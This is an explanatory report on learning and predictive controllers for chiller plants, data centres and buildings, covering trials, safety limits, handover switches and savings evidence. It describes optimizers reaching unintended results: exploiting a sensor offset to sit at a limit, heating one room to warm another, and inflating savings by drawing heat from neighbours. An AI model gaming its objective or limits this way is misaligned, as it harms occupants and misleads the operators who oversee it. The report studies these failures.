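The team compared rival methods on a test rig with 22 servers because the operator would not have accepted riskier methods in the live rooms. Two other learning methods kept energy use low but did badly on the temperature limit. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a similar contrast in earlier work. A controller that started by imitating existing operation and had its actions corrected by a separate step broke temperature limits far less often than one with penalties in its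 reward.

Operators remain wary of letting AI control equipment. Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data-centre operators, gave such control a trust rating of 35%. 01net's *Uptime Institute 16th Annual 2026 Global Data Center Survey* (2026) reports that operators trust AI most for lower-risk work, such as analysing sensor data and predicting maintenance, rather than for autonomous control. New trials still continue. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes one that was due to start in July 2026.

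### Two sites on alternate days

The trials that Luo and colleagues published in 2022 are worth studying closely because the paper describes the controller's limits, and the problems those limits caused, in unusual detail. The trials are older than most of this work, and their savings were smaller than those of Zhan's team.

DeepMind partnered with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems, on trials at two sites. One was a university chiller plant that cooled several campus buildings. The other was a commercial complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, during a change of season.

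The learning agent and Trane's conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days, so both worked in similar weather and under similar loads. The team then sorted the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the two controllers only within the same group. Suppose the agent saved 15% in a cool, lightly loaded group that covered 100 hours and 3% in a hot, heavily loaded one that covered 50. The weighted saving would be

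$$\frac{100 \times 15\% + 50 \times 3\%}{150} = 11\%$$

The agent cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller before the trials, so it was harder to beat than the controller at an average plant. The agent did best in cool weather at low load. On hot days with high load, the machines ran near full capacity, which left the agent fewer choices.

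Alternating the controllers daily makes the energy comparison stronger than Google's before-and-after figures, but it hides some side effects. The team excluded the first two hours after each handover to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. If the agent had handed over a building that was slightly too warm, the comparison would have missed the energy used to cool it during those two hours. Wear is also hard to attribute to either controller because both used the same chillers.

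Luo and colleagues write that occupants were as comfortable as before, judging by the limits that the building managers had set. The agent kept to the limits on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. The paper reports no occupant survey or complaint count, so the evidence for comfort depends on how well the limits reflect it.

### Choosing one command from 100,000

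The agent chose new settings every five minutes and had about a minute to do so. It worked in four steps.

1. It generated possible commands. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there are about 10 million combinations. The program built them up one setting at a time and dropped those that already broke an action constraint, which left about 100,000.
2. Ten neural networks each predicted the plant's energy use and the 24 limited sensor readings over the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit they predicted the highest reading in that time, and for a lower limit the lowest.
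3. It rejected every command that came too close to a limit. With μ as the average of the ten predictions, σ as their standard deviation and u as an upper limit, a command survived only if

$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

4. It chose the surviving command with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding one standard deviation for uncertainty.

Here is an invented example with an upper limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C) on the temperature of the chilled water.

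| Command | Predicted peak temperature | Uncertainty | Sum | Predicted power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.6 °F | 0.5 | 45.1 °F | 600 ± 5 kW | rejected |
| B | 44.3 °F | 0.4 | 44.7 °F | 615 ± 5 kW | chosen |
| C | 44.2 °F | 0.3 | 44.5 °F | 610 ± 20 kW | permitted, but counts as 630 kW |
| D | 43.0 °F | 0.2 | 43.2 °F | 640 ± 5 kW | permitted, but uses more energy |

Command A uses the least power and would probably have kept the water below 45 °F, but the agent rejects it because the sum is 0.1 °F too high, and would do so however much energy the command saved.

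The agent explored at 5% of the steps, or about 14 times a day. At those steps, it subtracted the uncertainty in energy use instead of adding it, then picked a command at random, favoring those with low totals. Command C, at 590 kW, would be the most likely choice. This exploration produces informative data, and the exploratory commands had to pass the same limits as the others.

The safety margin is thinner than it may look. Even if σ described the prediction errors exactly and the errors followed a normal distribution, a command at the edge of the test would break the limit 16% of the time. The spread between networks measures only how much their predictions differ, and all ten networks were trained on the same plant's data, so they could all make the same error. Searching 100,000 commands for the one with the lowest predicted energy use also tends to find commands that look safe and efficient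 partly because of prediction errors.

### Neither prices nor guarantees

Luo and colleagues considered the two usual ways to handle limits on sensor readings, soft constraints and hard constraints. Soft constraints need a penalty weight for each kind of violation, and the team found these weights very hard to obtain. Somebody would have had to decide how many kilowatt-hours it was worth using to keep the water one degree cooler, and make a similar judgment for the other readings. Hard constraints were no better, because future readings depend on the weather and on how many people turn up, so nobody can guarantee them. The managers could also accept some small violations, which hard constraints don't allow.

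The team therefore applied strict limits to the predictions and accepted that the real readings would sometimes fall outside them. The agent's reward does not penalize these violations, but the next day's retraining includes the readings.

This approach avoids penalty weights, but someone still had to decide how much the agent could violate a limit before it automatically lost control of the plant. A manager can judge this amount more easily than a penalty weight because it is in degrees or gallons per minute.

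Zhan and colleagues did use fixed prices, and their limits held. They set each weight by formula, so that energy and temperature terms had similar sizes in past data. Multiplying the weight on air temperature by five or ten made little difference on the test rig. Their penalty for a reading T against a limit of 25 °C has the form

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{\,T-25}\big)$$

The penalty is 0.31 at 24 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 1.31 at 26 °C, so the policy loses reward before the air reaches the limit. Training also kept the policy close to the actions in past records. Fixed penalty weights may be easier to use in a server room, where a few similar temperatures matter most, than in a chiller plant with 24 limits of different kinds.

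### Predictions that ignored the command

Rejecting commands by their predicted results works only if the predictions depend on the command. In early versions of the agent they often did not, because the historical data came from the conventional controller, which followed fixed rules and left many settings unchanged. A network could fit this data well using only the weather and the load. If it predicts the same water temperature for every command, a limit on that temperature rejects either all 100,000 commands or none.

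Luo and colleagues found this fault, which did not show up in the ordinary measure of prediction error, by changing one setting at a time and comparing the change in the prediction with what engineers expected. One test covered how energy use should respond when the water setpoint moves half a degree from 42 °F. Another covered the effect of running one chiller instead of two. One chiller used less energy than two at a load of about 200 tons (700 kW of cooling), but more at 800 tons. The team scored models on a few dozen such relationships and used the combined score to decide which model to deploy.

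To improve the score, the researchers cut the sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and trained only on data from the agent's own operation, although the conventional controller had produced about ten times as much. They accepted that these changes sometimes made the ordinary prediction error worse.

A later approach builds such knowledge into the model from the start. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recommends rules such as "more coolant flow never reduces cooling power", which stop a model from learning false relationships that could lead to unsafe advice. Both methods cover only the relationships an engineer thinks of.

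### Writing the limits down

The managers' difficulty in listing their limits beforehand is easier to understand from one of the limits that Luo and colleagues print. In simpler notation, it is

$$T \le \min\big(T_{max},\; G+3\big), \qquad G = \text{clip}\Big(G_a + (G_b-G_a)\,\frac{x-x_a}{x_b-x_a},\; G_b,\; G_a\Big)$$

Here T is a measured temperature, and the clip keeps the target G between G_b and G_a. The other symbols are sensor readings and values that the manager chose, some of which may change over time. Suppose T is the temperature of the chilled water and x is the outdoor temperature. The target falls from 48 to 42 °F as the outdoor temperature rises from 60 to 80 °F. The water may be up to 3 °F warmer than its target, but never warmer than 50 °F. The limit is therefore 50 °F on a 60-degree day, 48 °F on a 70-degree day and 45 °F on an 85-degree day. A manager might express the same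 rule as "colder water when it's hot out, give or take a few degrees".

The 59 action constraints had to hold without exception. A program can block any command that violates one, but it can't ensure that a command satisfying all 59 exists, because individually reasonable limits can conflict. For example, one limit might require two condenser-water pumps to run on warm days. Another might require at least 1,800 gallons a minute through each running pump, and a third might cap the total at 3,400 gallons a minute while only one chiller is on. On a warm day with one chiller running, the first two limits would require at least 3,600 gallons a minute, so no command could satisfy all three.

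Such conflicts occurred in the trials. At some steps the agent produced no command, and the team traced this to limits that contradicted each other. Regular comparisons with the conventional controller exposed another mistake in the limits, which several times ruled out an action that the conventional controller took and the agent would otherwise have chosen. Some limits on sensor readings were so tight that both the agent and the conventional controller broke them. The team and Trane corrected the limits in each case.

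In all of these cases, the limits were too strict or contradicted each other. Such mistakes are easy to notice because the agent stops, constantly breaks the limit or saves less energy than expected. A limit that is too loose or missing produces no error message, because the agent still finds a command, and measured energy use may even fall. Debugging the list of limits in response to failures therefore tends to loosen it, unless somebody also looks for missing limits.

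The conventional controller's past use of an action is decent evidence that the action is safe, since the plant survived it. But the controller used that action under particular conditions and with its own choices for the other settings. Once the limit is gone, the agent can combine the action with settings that nobody has tried with it.

### The two-hour limit on chillers

The two-hour limit on starting and stopping chillers required a much longer forecast than the other limits did. For most settings, the agent needed to forecast only 5 to 15 minutes ahead. Before switching off a chiller, it had to predict whether the remaining chillers could carry the load for two hours.

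Suppose each chiller can supply 600 tons of cooling, and the load at 9:00 is 500 tons. A 15-minute forecast shows that one chiller is enough, so the agent switches off the second to save energy. By 10:00, after the period the forecast covered, the shops have filled and the load is 800 tons, but the second chiller can't start again until 11:00. The agent must then either break the two-hour limit or let the water get too warm.

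Luo and colleagues solved this by using rules to set the number of running chillers. Engineers wrote the rules from past data and their knowledge of what was safe. The learned model then chose the remaining settings with that number fixed. The researchers also excluded decisions about the chillers' starting order from the trials. That order could change only every few weeks, and the machines had to share running time over several weeks, which a 15-minute forecast could not account for.

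Hand-written rules are less flexible and give up whatever savings a good two-hour forecast could find. But an engineer can read them and predict what they will do. The two-hour limit restricts only how often a chiller cycles within a short time, so it would still permit 12 cycles a day.

*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a study of an Australian university, handles the same harm differently. Its controller chooses which chillers run, and frequent switching lowers its reward but is not forbidden. The controller will therefore start a chiller an extra time if the gain elsewhere is large enough. This is sensible on an unusual day if the penalty reflects the cost of wear, but a penalty that is too low allows excessive wear on the chillers.

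### A setpoint of 47 °F for a limit of 45 °F

A chiller has its own sensor for the temperature of the water that leaves it. The water then flows into a common pipe, where a master sensor measures the supply temperature. At one point the limit on the master reading was 45 °F, and the chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the master. With a setpoint of 45 °F, the chiller would have cooled the water until the master sensor read 43 °F, colder than necessary. The agent had learned the difference between the two readings from past data, so it set the chiller to 47 °F, and the master sensor read 45 °F.

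Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, since warmer water takes less energy to produce. It is an improvement if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one, but the difference between the two readings isn't enough to determine which is wrong.

| | Chiller sensor reads 2 °F too high | Master sensor reads 2 °F too low |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint 45 °F: master reading | 43 °F | 43 °F |
| Setpoint 45 °F: real temperature | 43 °F | 45 °F |
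| Setpoint 47 °F: master reading | 45 °F | 45 °F |
| Setpoint 47 °F: real temperature | 45 °F | 47 °F |

If the master sensor is wrong, the agent's correction makes the water 2 °F too warm, even though the logged temperature is exactly at the limit. Warmer water removes less heat and moisture from the air, so the building may become warm and damp. A controller with a fixed setpoint of 45 °F would have wasted some energy in one case but stayed within the limit in both.

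There is some evidence that the chillers' sensors were at fault. In one example from the trials, the readings shifted sharply after someone recalibrated these sensors. The two sensors also measure at slightly different places, so even accurate sensors may disagree a little.

Recalibrating a sensor can itself cause the agent to break a temperature limit. Suppose a technician corrects the chiller's sensor overnight. In the morning the networks still predict that a setpoint of 47 °F gives a reading of 45 °F, but it now gives 47 °F. The agent would keep breaking the limit until it had learned from enough new data or was no longer in control of the plant. Luo and colleagues list recalibration among the changes that made learning difficult.

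The risk comes from optimizing right up to a limit. Chauhan's *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems* describes a simulated data hall where the air entering the servers was limited to 27 °C. The conventional controller kept the hottest server intake at about 24 °C, while the learning controller let it rise to about 27 °C. If the sensor read 1 °C too low, the real temperatures would be about 25 and 28 °C, and only the learning controller would have broken the limit. Conventional operation often wastes energy by keeping a margin like this, but the margin also protects against undetected errors.

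The team's data checks looked for missing values, impossible readings, sudden jumps and sensors stuck at one value. A steady error of 2 °F could pass all four checks. Comparing a chiller's sensor with the master sensor when only that chiller is running exposes such an error, because the two should agree. Someone then has to measure the pipe temperature with a third thermometer before letting the agent exploit the difference.

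### Handing control back

Trane's conventional controller was the default, and the agent's recommendations had no effect on the plant until an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. Control could return to the conventional controller in three ways.

- Automatically, if the agent broke a limit by more than the tolerable amount.
- Automatically, if the agent produced no command, whether because of a software fault or because the limits conflicted.
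- By hand, if either the DeepMind and Google team or the provider of the building management system was uncomfortable with a recommendation.

Either DeepMind or Trane could stop the agent without the other's consent. After a manual stop, only Trane, which ran the building management system, could restart it, and it had to do so manually. The paper does not report how often control returned to the building management system, but it mentions that the team sometimes found data faults because the agent had lost control.

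The automatic switch covers only harms on the list. If the master water sensor reads 2 °F too low, the agent, the test of its predictions and the switch all fail to react because they all depend on that reading. Google's arrangement for direct control offers some protection against mistakes in the list, because the local control system has its own limits. Trane's building management system also ran separate safety checks. A second list helps most when different people write it and it uses different sensors.

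Falling back to the conventional controller also takes time to work. If the agent has just switched off a chiller that can't restart for two hours, the conventional controller must run the plant without it until then. The conventional controller is a good fallback because its behavior is well understood, but in these trials it broke some of the listed limits too.

Operators can recognize a harmful situation that no rule covers and stop the optimizer manually, but only if they are watching and know the plant well. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) describes concerns about how AI tools will affect the performance of data-centre staff, especially as newer models make more of the decisions. Operators who rarely run a plant may become slower to notice that a recommendation is wrong.

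The people in the apartments and the clinic could not turn off the agent themselves. If a room became too warm or damp while every reading stayed within its limit, somebody there would have had to complain, and the complaint would have had to reach someone who could stop it.

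## Savings figures that hide costs moved to other rooms and later days

A savings figure covers only the rooms and days that researchers metered. An optimizer can improve the figure by using less energy, but also by drawing on heat that equipment next door supplies or that the walls stored before the test began.

### Heat from the room next door

Suppose an optimizer lets one conference room fall to 19 °C overnight while the offices around it stay at 21 °C. The conference room's heater runs less, but the offices' heaters run more because heat flows through the walls into the colder room. Researchers who meter only the conference room miss the extra heating in the offices.

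Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, calculate the size of this error. They use thermal conductance, the heat that flows between two spaces for each degree of difference between them. In their example, the controlled room has a conductance of 45 W per degree to the outdoors and 90 W per degree to the rest of the building. If the room is one degree colder, it loses 45 W less to the outdoors and draws 90 W more from its neighbours. Its own heater therefore supplies 135 W less, but the neighbours' heaters supply 90 W more, and the building saves only 45 W. In general,

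$$\frac{\text{overstatement}}{\text{true saving}} = \frac{\alpha_{neighbour}}{\alpha_{outdoors}}$$

where α is the conductance. The ratio here is 2, so the apparent saving is three times the true one. The formula assumes that the neighbours stay at their usual temperature, that heat costs the same in both zones, that its price changes slowly, and that the room ends the test as warm as it began.

Khabbazi and Kircher simulated this building over five cold days in Indiana, with the optimizer in charge of a quarter of the floor area.

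| Heating cost | Controlled room | Rest of building | Whole building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual control | $10.17 | $30.49 | $40.66 |
| Optimizer in one room | $8.34 | $31.70 | $40.04 |
| Change | −$1.83 | +$1.21 | −$0.62 |

The room appears to save $1.83, or 18% of its heating cost. Heating the rest of the building costs $1.21 more, so the true saving is $0.62, about 1.5% of the building's bill. The room's figure overstates the true saving by 195%, close to the 200% the formula predicts.

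A room in the middle of a building has no direct contact with the outdoors, so its outdoor conductance is zero. If an optimizer turns down that room's heater and the rooms along the building's outer surfaces stay as warm as before, the building loses just as much heat, because heat escapes only through those surfaces. The neighbouring rooms' heaters supply every watt that the inner room's heater no longer does, so none of the apparent saving is real.

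Most rooms fall between these cases. For a square room with a perfectly insulated floor and ceiling, and outside walls that insulate twice as well as the inside ones, the formula gives:

| Outside walls | Overstatement relative to true saving | Share of apparent saving that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 60% |
| 2 | 200% | 33% |
| 1 | 600% | 14% |
| 0 | no true saving | 0% |

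Better insulation on the outside walls makes the error in the savings figure larger, because keeping a room colder then prevents less heat loss to the outdoors, while the room still draws as much heat from neighbouring rooms.

### Prices that change during the day

In *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates* (2026), Khabbazi and Kircher tested the formula on a simulated two-storey house over a 90-day winter. Model predictive control (MPC) controlled the lower floor, and the upper floor stayed at 21 °C. The formula predicted that savings would be overstated by 190%.

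| Heat pump, by electricity price | Apparent saving downstairs | Added cost upstairs | True saving | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same price all day | $82.95 | $53.89 | $29.06 | 185% |
| Price varies by time of day | $103.02 | $40.64 | $62.38 | 65% |

With varying prices, about two thirds of the true saving came from heating the lower floor during cheap hours and letting it cool during expensive ones. The formula covers only savings from a colder room, so it greatly overstated the error here. In all four simulated cases, including two with electric resistance heaters, the formula gave an upper limit on the error. An optimizer could therefore cut the heating bill even in a purely interior room by storing heat when prices are low, although it could not reduce the heat that the building needs.

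The simulated house uses the same equations as the theory, so the close agreement confirms the mathematics but is weak evidence of how real walls and air currents behave. Khabbazi and Kircher propose a field test in a two-storey house with the optimizer on one floor.

### Who pays for the borrowed heat

If one owner pays for all the heating, the $1.83 figure is an accounting error, but the owner still saves $0.62. If the neighbours pay their own bills, the extra $1.21 they pay is also a side effect, because the optimizer's objective doesn't include their costs. If a neighbour's heater is already at full power on a very cold night, the neighbour gets a colder room instead of a higher bill.

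*Individual energy savings for individual flats in blocks of flats* (Nielsen and Rose, 2014) calculated the effect for Danish housing. In a block from 1960, lowering the temperature of one inner flat from 21 to 19 °C cut its heating demand by 71%, but the four adjoining flats needed 7 to 18% more heat. Lowering the temperature of every flat cut demand by 20%. By these figures, the single colder flat used about 4.2 MWh a year less and its neighbours about 3.6 MWh more, so their extra heating offset roughly 85% of the saving. The neighbours would have trouble finding out why their bills rose, since keeping their own flats warmer could equally be the cause.

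*Relocation of heat loss between apartments in pre-war tenements* gives similar results for a renovated Polish building. Underheated flats needed 55 to 69% less energy, and adjacent ones needed 6 to 29% more. In both studies the cause is a low indoor temperature, so an optimizer that lowered the temperature in a single flat would also increase the energy its neighbors need.

Controlling the whole building removes this incentive, but an optimizer may still heat one room to warm another. In *Experimental evaluation of model predictive control and fuzzy logic control*, Langner, Kovačević and colleagues tested model predictive control (MPC) in a house where the heating pipes to every room passed through the kitchen. When automatically opened windows chilled the kitchen, MPC turned on the heating in a bedroom because the pipe to it would also warm the kitchen. The researchers called this technically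 optimal but undesirable and removed that heat flow from the model. MPC also had the highest peak demand of the three controllers. They warn that such peaks could affect how fairly a district heating network, which supplies many buildings from shared pipes, distributes its heat.

### What 206 field tests show

Khabbazi and Kircher recount that a team in 1990 pre-cooled the floors next to its test floor to limit heat transfer between them, and that another in 2002 extended its controller to the whole building for the same reason. Later researchers mostly dropped these precautions. Of the 80 commercial-building papers in the 2025 review by Khabbazi and colleagues, 46 involved control of only part of a building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for heat from adjacent zones when reporting savings.

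For that review, Khabbazi and colleagues searched Google Scholar, Scopus and publishers' databases for peer-reviewed field tests of MPC and RL. They contacted 32 researchers for details missing from their papers, and 26 replied. They weighted each reported saving by the length of the test, so a 60-day test counted ten times as much as a six-day one. Then they removed tests whose methods might make the savings unreliable.

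| Requirement | Tests removed | Tests left |
|---|---|---|
| All field tests | – | 206 |
| Compares with measured energy use, not a simulation | 54 | 152 |
| Controls a whole building or a large part of one | 70 | 82 |
| Lasts at least seven days | 13 | 69 |
| Reports its methods fully enough to check | 16 | 53 |

The remaining 53 tests come from 30 papers, or 29% of the 104. The other 71% used methods that may give unreliable savings estimates, though some of their figures could still be right.

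Khabbazi and colleagues distrust simulated baselines because a building model's error is often as large as the 10 to 20% that an optimizer typically saves. Researchers also tune these models by hand and could unconsciously make the conventional controller look worse. In commercial buildings, reported energy savings averaged 23% in tests with simulated baselines and 17% in tests with measured ones.

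The difference between part-building and whole-building control was larger. In commercial buildings, reported energy savings averaged 27% in part-building tests and 13% in whole-building tests. With groups of 40 and 26 tests, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004).

The published measurements show that difference, but its cause is conjecture. Khabbazi and colleagues attribute it to uncounted heat from neighbouring zones. Their explanation is plausible, because by Khabbazi and Kircher's formula a typical conductance ratio of about 1.1 would be enough to turn 13% into 27%, and their own example has a ratio of 2. But the two groups of tests took place in different buildings with different controllers. Researchers may also have picked rooms that wasted a lot of energy, or found a single room easier to control well.

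The evidence from homes is less consistent. Part-building tests reported savings of 25% and whole-building tests 23%, but the first group had only nine tests. An earlier survey of 12 home studies, in *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024), found savings of 36% for part-building tests and 15% for whole-building tests. With so few tests, the result depends heavily on which studies a survey includes.

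### Heat from the walls

A building's walls, floors and furniture also store heat. If an optimizer keeps the rooms cooler than usual, these materials release heat into the air, and the heater runs less. When the test ends, the conventional controller has to warm them up again, but the researchers have already stopped measuring energy use.

The room used in earlier examples, which stores 10 kWh per degree and needs 3,700 W to stay at 21 °C when it is 0 °C outside, shows how much this can matter. Suppose an optimizer holds it at 19 °C. The room loses 400 W less to the outdoors for as long as the test lasts, which is a true saving of 11%. It also gives up 20 kWh of stored heat, once, which the next controller must replace. Ignoring the hours the room takes to cool and reheat, the figures are:

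| Length of test | Apparent saving | True saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33% | 11% |
| 3 days | 18% | 11% |
| 7 days | 14% | 11% |
| 30 days | 12% | 11% |

Among the tests that met the review's other requirements, short ones did report much larger savings.

| Average saving | Under seven days | Seven days or more |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, energy | 57% (4 tests) | 22% (16 tests) |
| Homes, cost | 42% (7 tests) | 16% (12 tests) |
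| Commercial buildings, energy | 41% (4 tests) | 15% (24 tests) |
| Commercial buildings, cost | no tests | 13% (6 tests) |

(The review's text describes the 57% and 22% as cost savings, but its chart shows them as energy savings.)

Khabbazi and colleagues again suggest stored heat only as a possible explanation. The groups of short tests are too small for a reliable statistical comparison. Favourable weather can also inflate the savings measured over a few days, and researchers may be more willing to publish a short test if it went well.

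*On the round-trip efficiency of an HVAC-based virtual battery* (Raman and Barooah, 2018) discusses experiments that measured the energy needed to restore a building's temperature afterward. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, a team raised and lowered the fan power in a large building over about half an hour, as a battery charges and discharges, and then resumed normal control. In almost all the tests, normal control needed considerable extra energy to bring the temperature back. On average, the building returned only about half the energy it had taken in.

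That figure was also misleading. Raman and Barooah prove, for a simplified building, that the loss approaches zero as the cycle repeats. The Los Alamos team ran only one cycle per test, so the recovery had a large effect on the result. A short test can therefore make a controller look worse than it is if researchers include the recovery, and better than it is if they don't.

Switching between controllers every day can double the error in measured savings. If the optimizer leaves the example room 2 °C colder each evening it runs and the conventional controller warms it up the next day, the optimizer's energy use is 20 kWh too low and the conventional controller's is 20 kWh too high, so the savings are overstated by 40 kWh. In the chiller-plant trials, DeepMind and its partners excluded the first two hours after each switch, which removes this error only if the building recovers within that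 time.

### Better tests

Khabbazi and colleagues recommend comparing an optimizer with measured operation of the same building or a similar one nearby. They also recommend that researchers control the whole building, or a large part that is well insulated from the rest, or else account for heat from adjacent zones. Their third recommendation is that tests last at least a week, preferably a month or more. Mulayim and colleagues met all three recommendations in month-long trials in an Indiana house. They also reported confidence intervals, which only 9% of the reviewed papers did. The 53 tests that passed the review's requirements averaged energy savings of 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings.

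When researchers can control only a few rooms, they can correct the result with Khabbazi and Kircher's method. They multiply the conductance to the neighbouring rooms by the number of degrees the room was colder than usual and by the price of heat, add up the results over the test, and subtract the total from the apparent saving. The correction requires an accurate conductance, which is hard to estimate in a real building. If the researchers in the $1.83 example underestimated it by 25%, they would subtract $0.91 instead of $1.21 and report a saving of $0.92, which is about 50% too high.

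The direct way to account for stored heat is to keep counting energy use until the building has returned to its starting state. *Incomplete Air Mixing Reduces the Efficiency of Commercial Buildings* (2025) describes an hour of "forced settling" after a test, in which the controller steers fan power back to its estimated normal level. If the estimate were wrong, the controller would push the building away from its normal state instead.

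Langner and colleagues avoided switching between controllers by running three at once in three identical houses in Karlsruhe. When all three houses had the same settings, one still used 5.1% less energy than the first. The researchers suspect that the other houses sheltered the one that used less from the wind, since the differences stayed below 1% on calm days. They kept the houses empty to make the comparison fair, so the test could not show how residents would respond.

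Few researchers can compare controllers side by side in identical houses. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* proposes choosing the controller at random, for example each day, so that changes in weather or occupancy are unlikely to favour one of them. The study applied a simulated change in chilled-water temperature to two years of energy records from 639 commercial buildings. Random switching typically needed 36 weeks, compared with 104 for the usual before-and-after method, and it improved accuracy by a median of 74% over that method. Stored heat carries over from one day to the next, so the study also examined the effect of dropping the data that follow a switch.

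## Harms beyond temperature: humidity, air quality, hygiene, wear and remote thermostat control

Even an accurate savings figure does not show damp rooms, stale air, bacteria in hot water or worn-out compressors. The evidence for these harms is uneven. Some comes from field measurements, some comes from simulation, and some concerns settings that people chose long before optimizers were used.

### Cool night air with too much water in it

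A cooling coil needs energy both to lower the air's temperature and to condense water vapour out of it, but most research on MPC for buildings models only the temperature.

*MPC for Energy Efficient HVAC Control with Humidity and Latent Heat Considerations* (Raman, Devaprasad and colleagues, 2019) simulated such a controller in a 465 m² auditorium at the University of Florida. The controller chose how much air to supply, how cold to make it, how much to reheat it and how much to take from outdoors. On a humid August night, with the room empty, it drew in outdoor air because that air was slightly cooler than the indoor air.

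An illustrative example shows why this was a mistake. If outdoor air is at 22 °C and 95% relative humidity, and indoor air is at 25 °C and 50%, each kilogram of outdoor air is 3 °C cooler, which saves about 3 kilojoules of cooling. But it also holds about 6 grams more water, which takes about 15 kilojoules to condense. A model without humidity would therefore show a saving, although using the outdoor air adds about 12 kilojoules per kilogram to the cooling load.

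Under the first version of the controller, the auditorium stayed within its temperature band, but its humidity was above the limit for many hours of the night. A second version, which modelled moisture and had a humidity limit, kept humidity within that limit and used about 5% less energy than the first.

The conventional controller avoided the problem by always cooling the supply air to 12.8 °C, which is cold enough to dry the air in the worst weather. On most days this is colder than necessary, and the building has to reheat the air. An optimizer that considers only temperature will treat the extra cooling as waste, which is usually correct but wrong when the air needs drying.

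Temperature-only model predictive control (MPC) can leave indoor air too humid, but the fault is hard to see in very hot weather, when the controller has to run the coil cold anyway and so dries the air. Raman, Chen and Barooah (2022), in *On energy-efficient HVAC operation with Model Predictive Control*, simulated 14 US climates for a week in each season, with a humidity limit of 60%. Temperature-only MPC kept the temperature within its band almost perfectly in every climate. In spring it broke the humidity limit by a wide margin in Miami, Gainesville and Dallas. In summer the large violations were in milder places such as Chicago, Seattle and Washington, and those in the three hotter cities were small, so a field trial in Miami in July would have found little wrong.

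These results come from simulations with perfect forecasts of weather and occupancy, and the researchers expected mould but did not observe it. Field evidence is hard to find because researchers often don't publish humidity readings. Raman and colleagues (2019) reviewed three earlier field demonstrations of MPC and could not tell whether any had kept the building dry enough. They also warned that trials of less than a few months may be too short, since mould needs a long damp period.

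The remedy is a humidity limit, preferably set with a margin below the highest acceptable level. *MPC-Based Hierarchical Control of a Multi-Zone Commercial HVAC System* (2021) set the limit at 60% where 65% was acceptable. In a simulated hot week in Gainesville, its controller kept humidity at that limit throughout and still cut energy use by 11%. A controller that always runs at its limit depends heavily on its humidity sensor. High-end home thermostats typically measure humidity only to within 5 to 10%, so a five-point margin would cover the error only in the more accurate ones.

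### A humidity error that broke a power limit

*Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (Pergantis, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) reports how ignoring humidity affected control of the air conditioner in an occupied home. The researchers tested two versions of their controller on 38 days in the summer of 2023, in the same 1920s Indiana house that Mulayim and colleagues used. One version assumed, based on the manufacturer's data, that 86% of the air conditioner's cooling always went to lowering the temperature and the rest to removing water from the air. The other predicted the split from the weather and the time of day.

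When the goal was a low electricity bill, the two versions did equally well. They used 2.32 and 2.34 kWh a day for each degree of difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, compared with 3.14 without MPC. Pergantis and colleagues then capped power at 2.5 kW between 4 and 8 pm, as a utility might request.

| Controller | Time above the limit, per day | Average excess while above it |
|---|---|---|
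| No MPC | 90 minutes | – |
| MPC, constant split | 54 minutes | 0.8 kW |
| MPC, predicted split | 11 minutes | 0.3 kW |

The electric power P needed for a given amount of temperature-lowering cooling Q is

$$P = \frac{Q}{\text{SHR} \times \text{COP}}$$

where SHR, the sensible heat ratio, is the share of cooling that lowers the temperature, and COP is the cooling delivered per unit of electricity. After the tests, the team found that the share had averaged 79%, not 86%. By this formula a planned 2.4 kW would turn into 2.6 kW on average, and into more than that in the most humid hours.

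This test was small, running each version under the power limit for seven days. It also provides less evidence about damp rooms than its title suggests, because neither version capped indoor humidity. The house has no mechanical intake of outdoor air, so the mistake that Raman and colleagues simulated in the auditorium could not happen there. The occupants reported mild discomfort once.

The test does show that a model can be accurate enough to optimize an objective but too crude to enforce a limit. An error that averages out over a month's bill can still push power over a limit on a humid afternoon. The building model had a similar fault, which the team corrected by hand before the power-limiting tests. The corrected model predicted power peaks much better, but its overall error grew from 1.2 to 1.4 kW, so choosing a model by overall error would have favored the uncorrected one.

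### Ventilation after the oil crisis

The best-documented harm from saving energy in buildings predates these optimizers. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's fact sheet *Sick Building Syndrome* (1991), ventilation standards in the early and mid-1900s called for about 15 cubic feet of outdoor air per minute (7 litres a second) for each occupant. After the 1973 oil embargo, national energy-saving measures called for cutting this to 5 cubic feet per minute.

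In the following years, office workers in many buildings complained of headaches, fatigue and irritated eyes and throats that eased when they went home. Doctors found no specific illness, and the complaints became known as sick building syndrome. In 1989 the American engineering society ASHRAE raised its standard's minimum back to 15 cubic feet per person, and to 20 in offices.

The order of events suggests that the cut caused the complaints, but doesn't prove it. EPA also lists fumes from carpets, furniture and copying machines, microbes in stagnant water, and stress at work as possible causes. Comparing ventilation rates directly gives better evidence. *Association of Ventilation Rates and CO2 Concentrations with Health and Other Responses* (Seppänen, Fisk and Mendell, 1999) reviewed 20 studies with close to 30,000 subjects. Almost all the studies found that people were worse off in some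 respect when ventilation was below 10 litres per second per person. Respiratory illness was 1.5 to 2 times as common with low ventilation as with high, and symptoms of sick building syndrome were 1.1 to 6 times as common.

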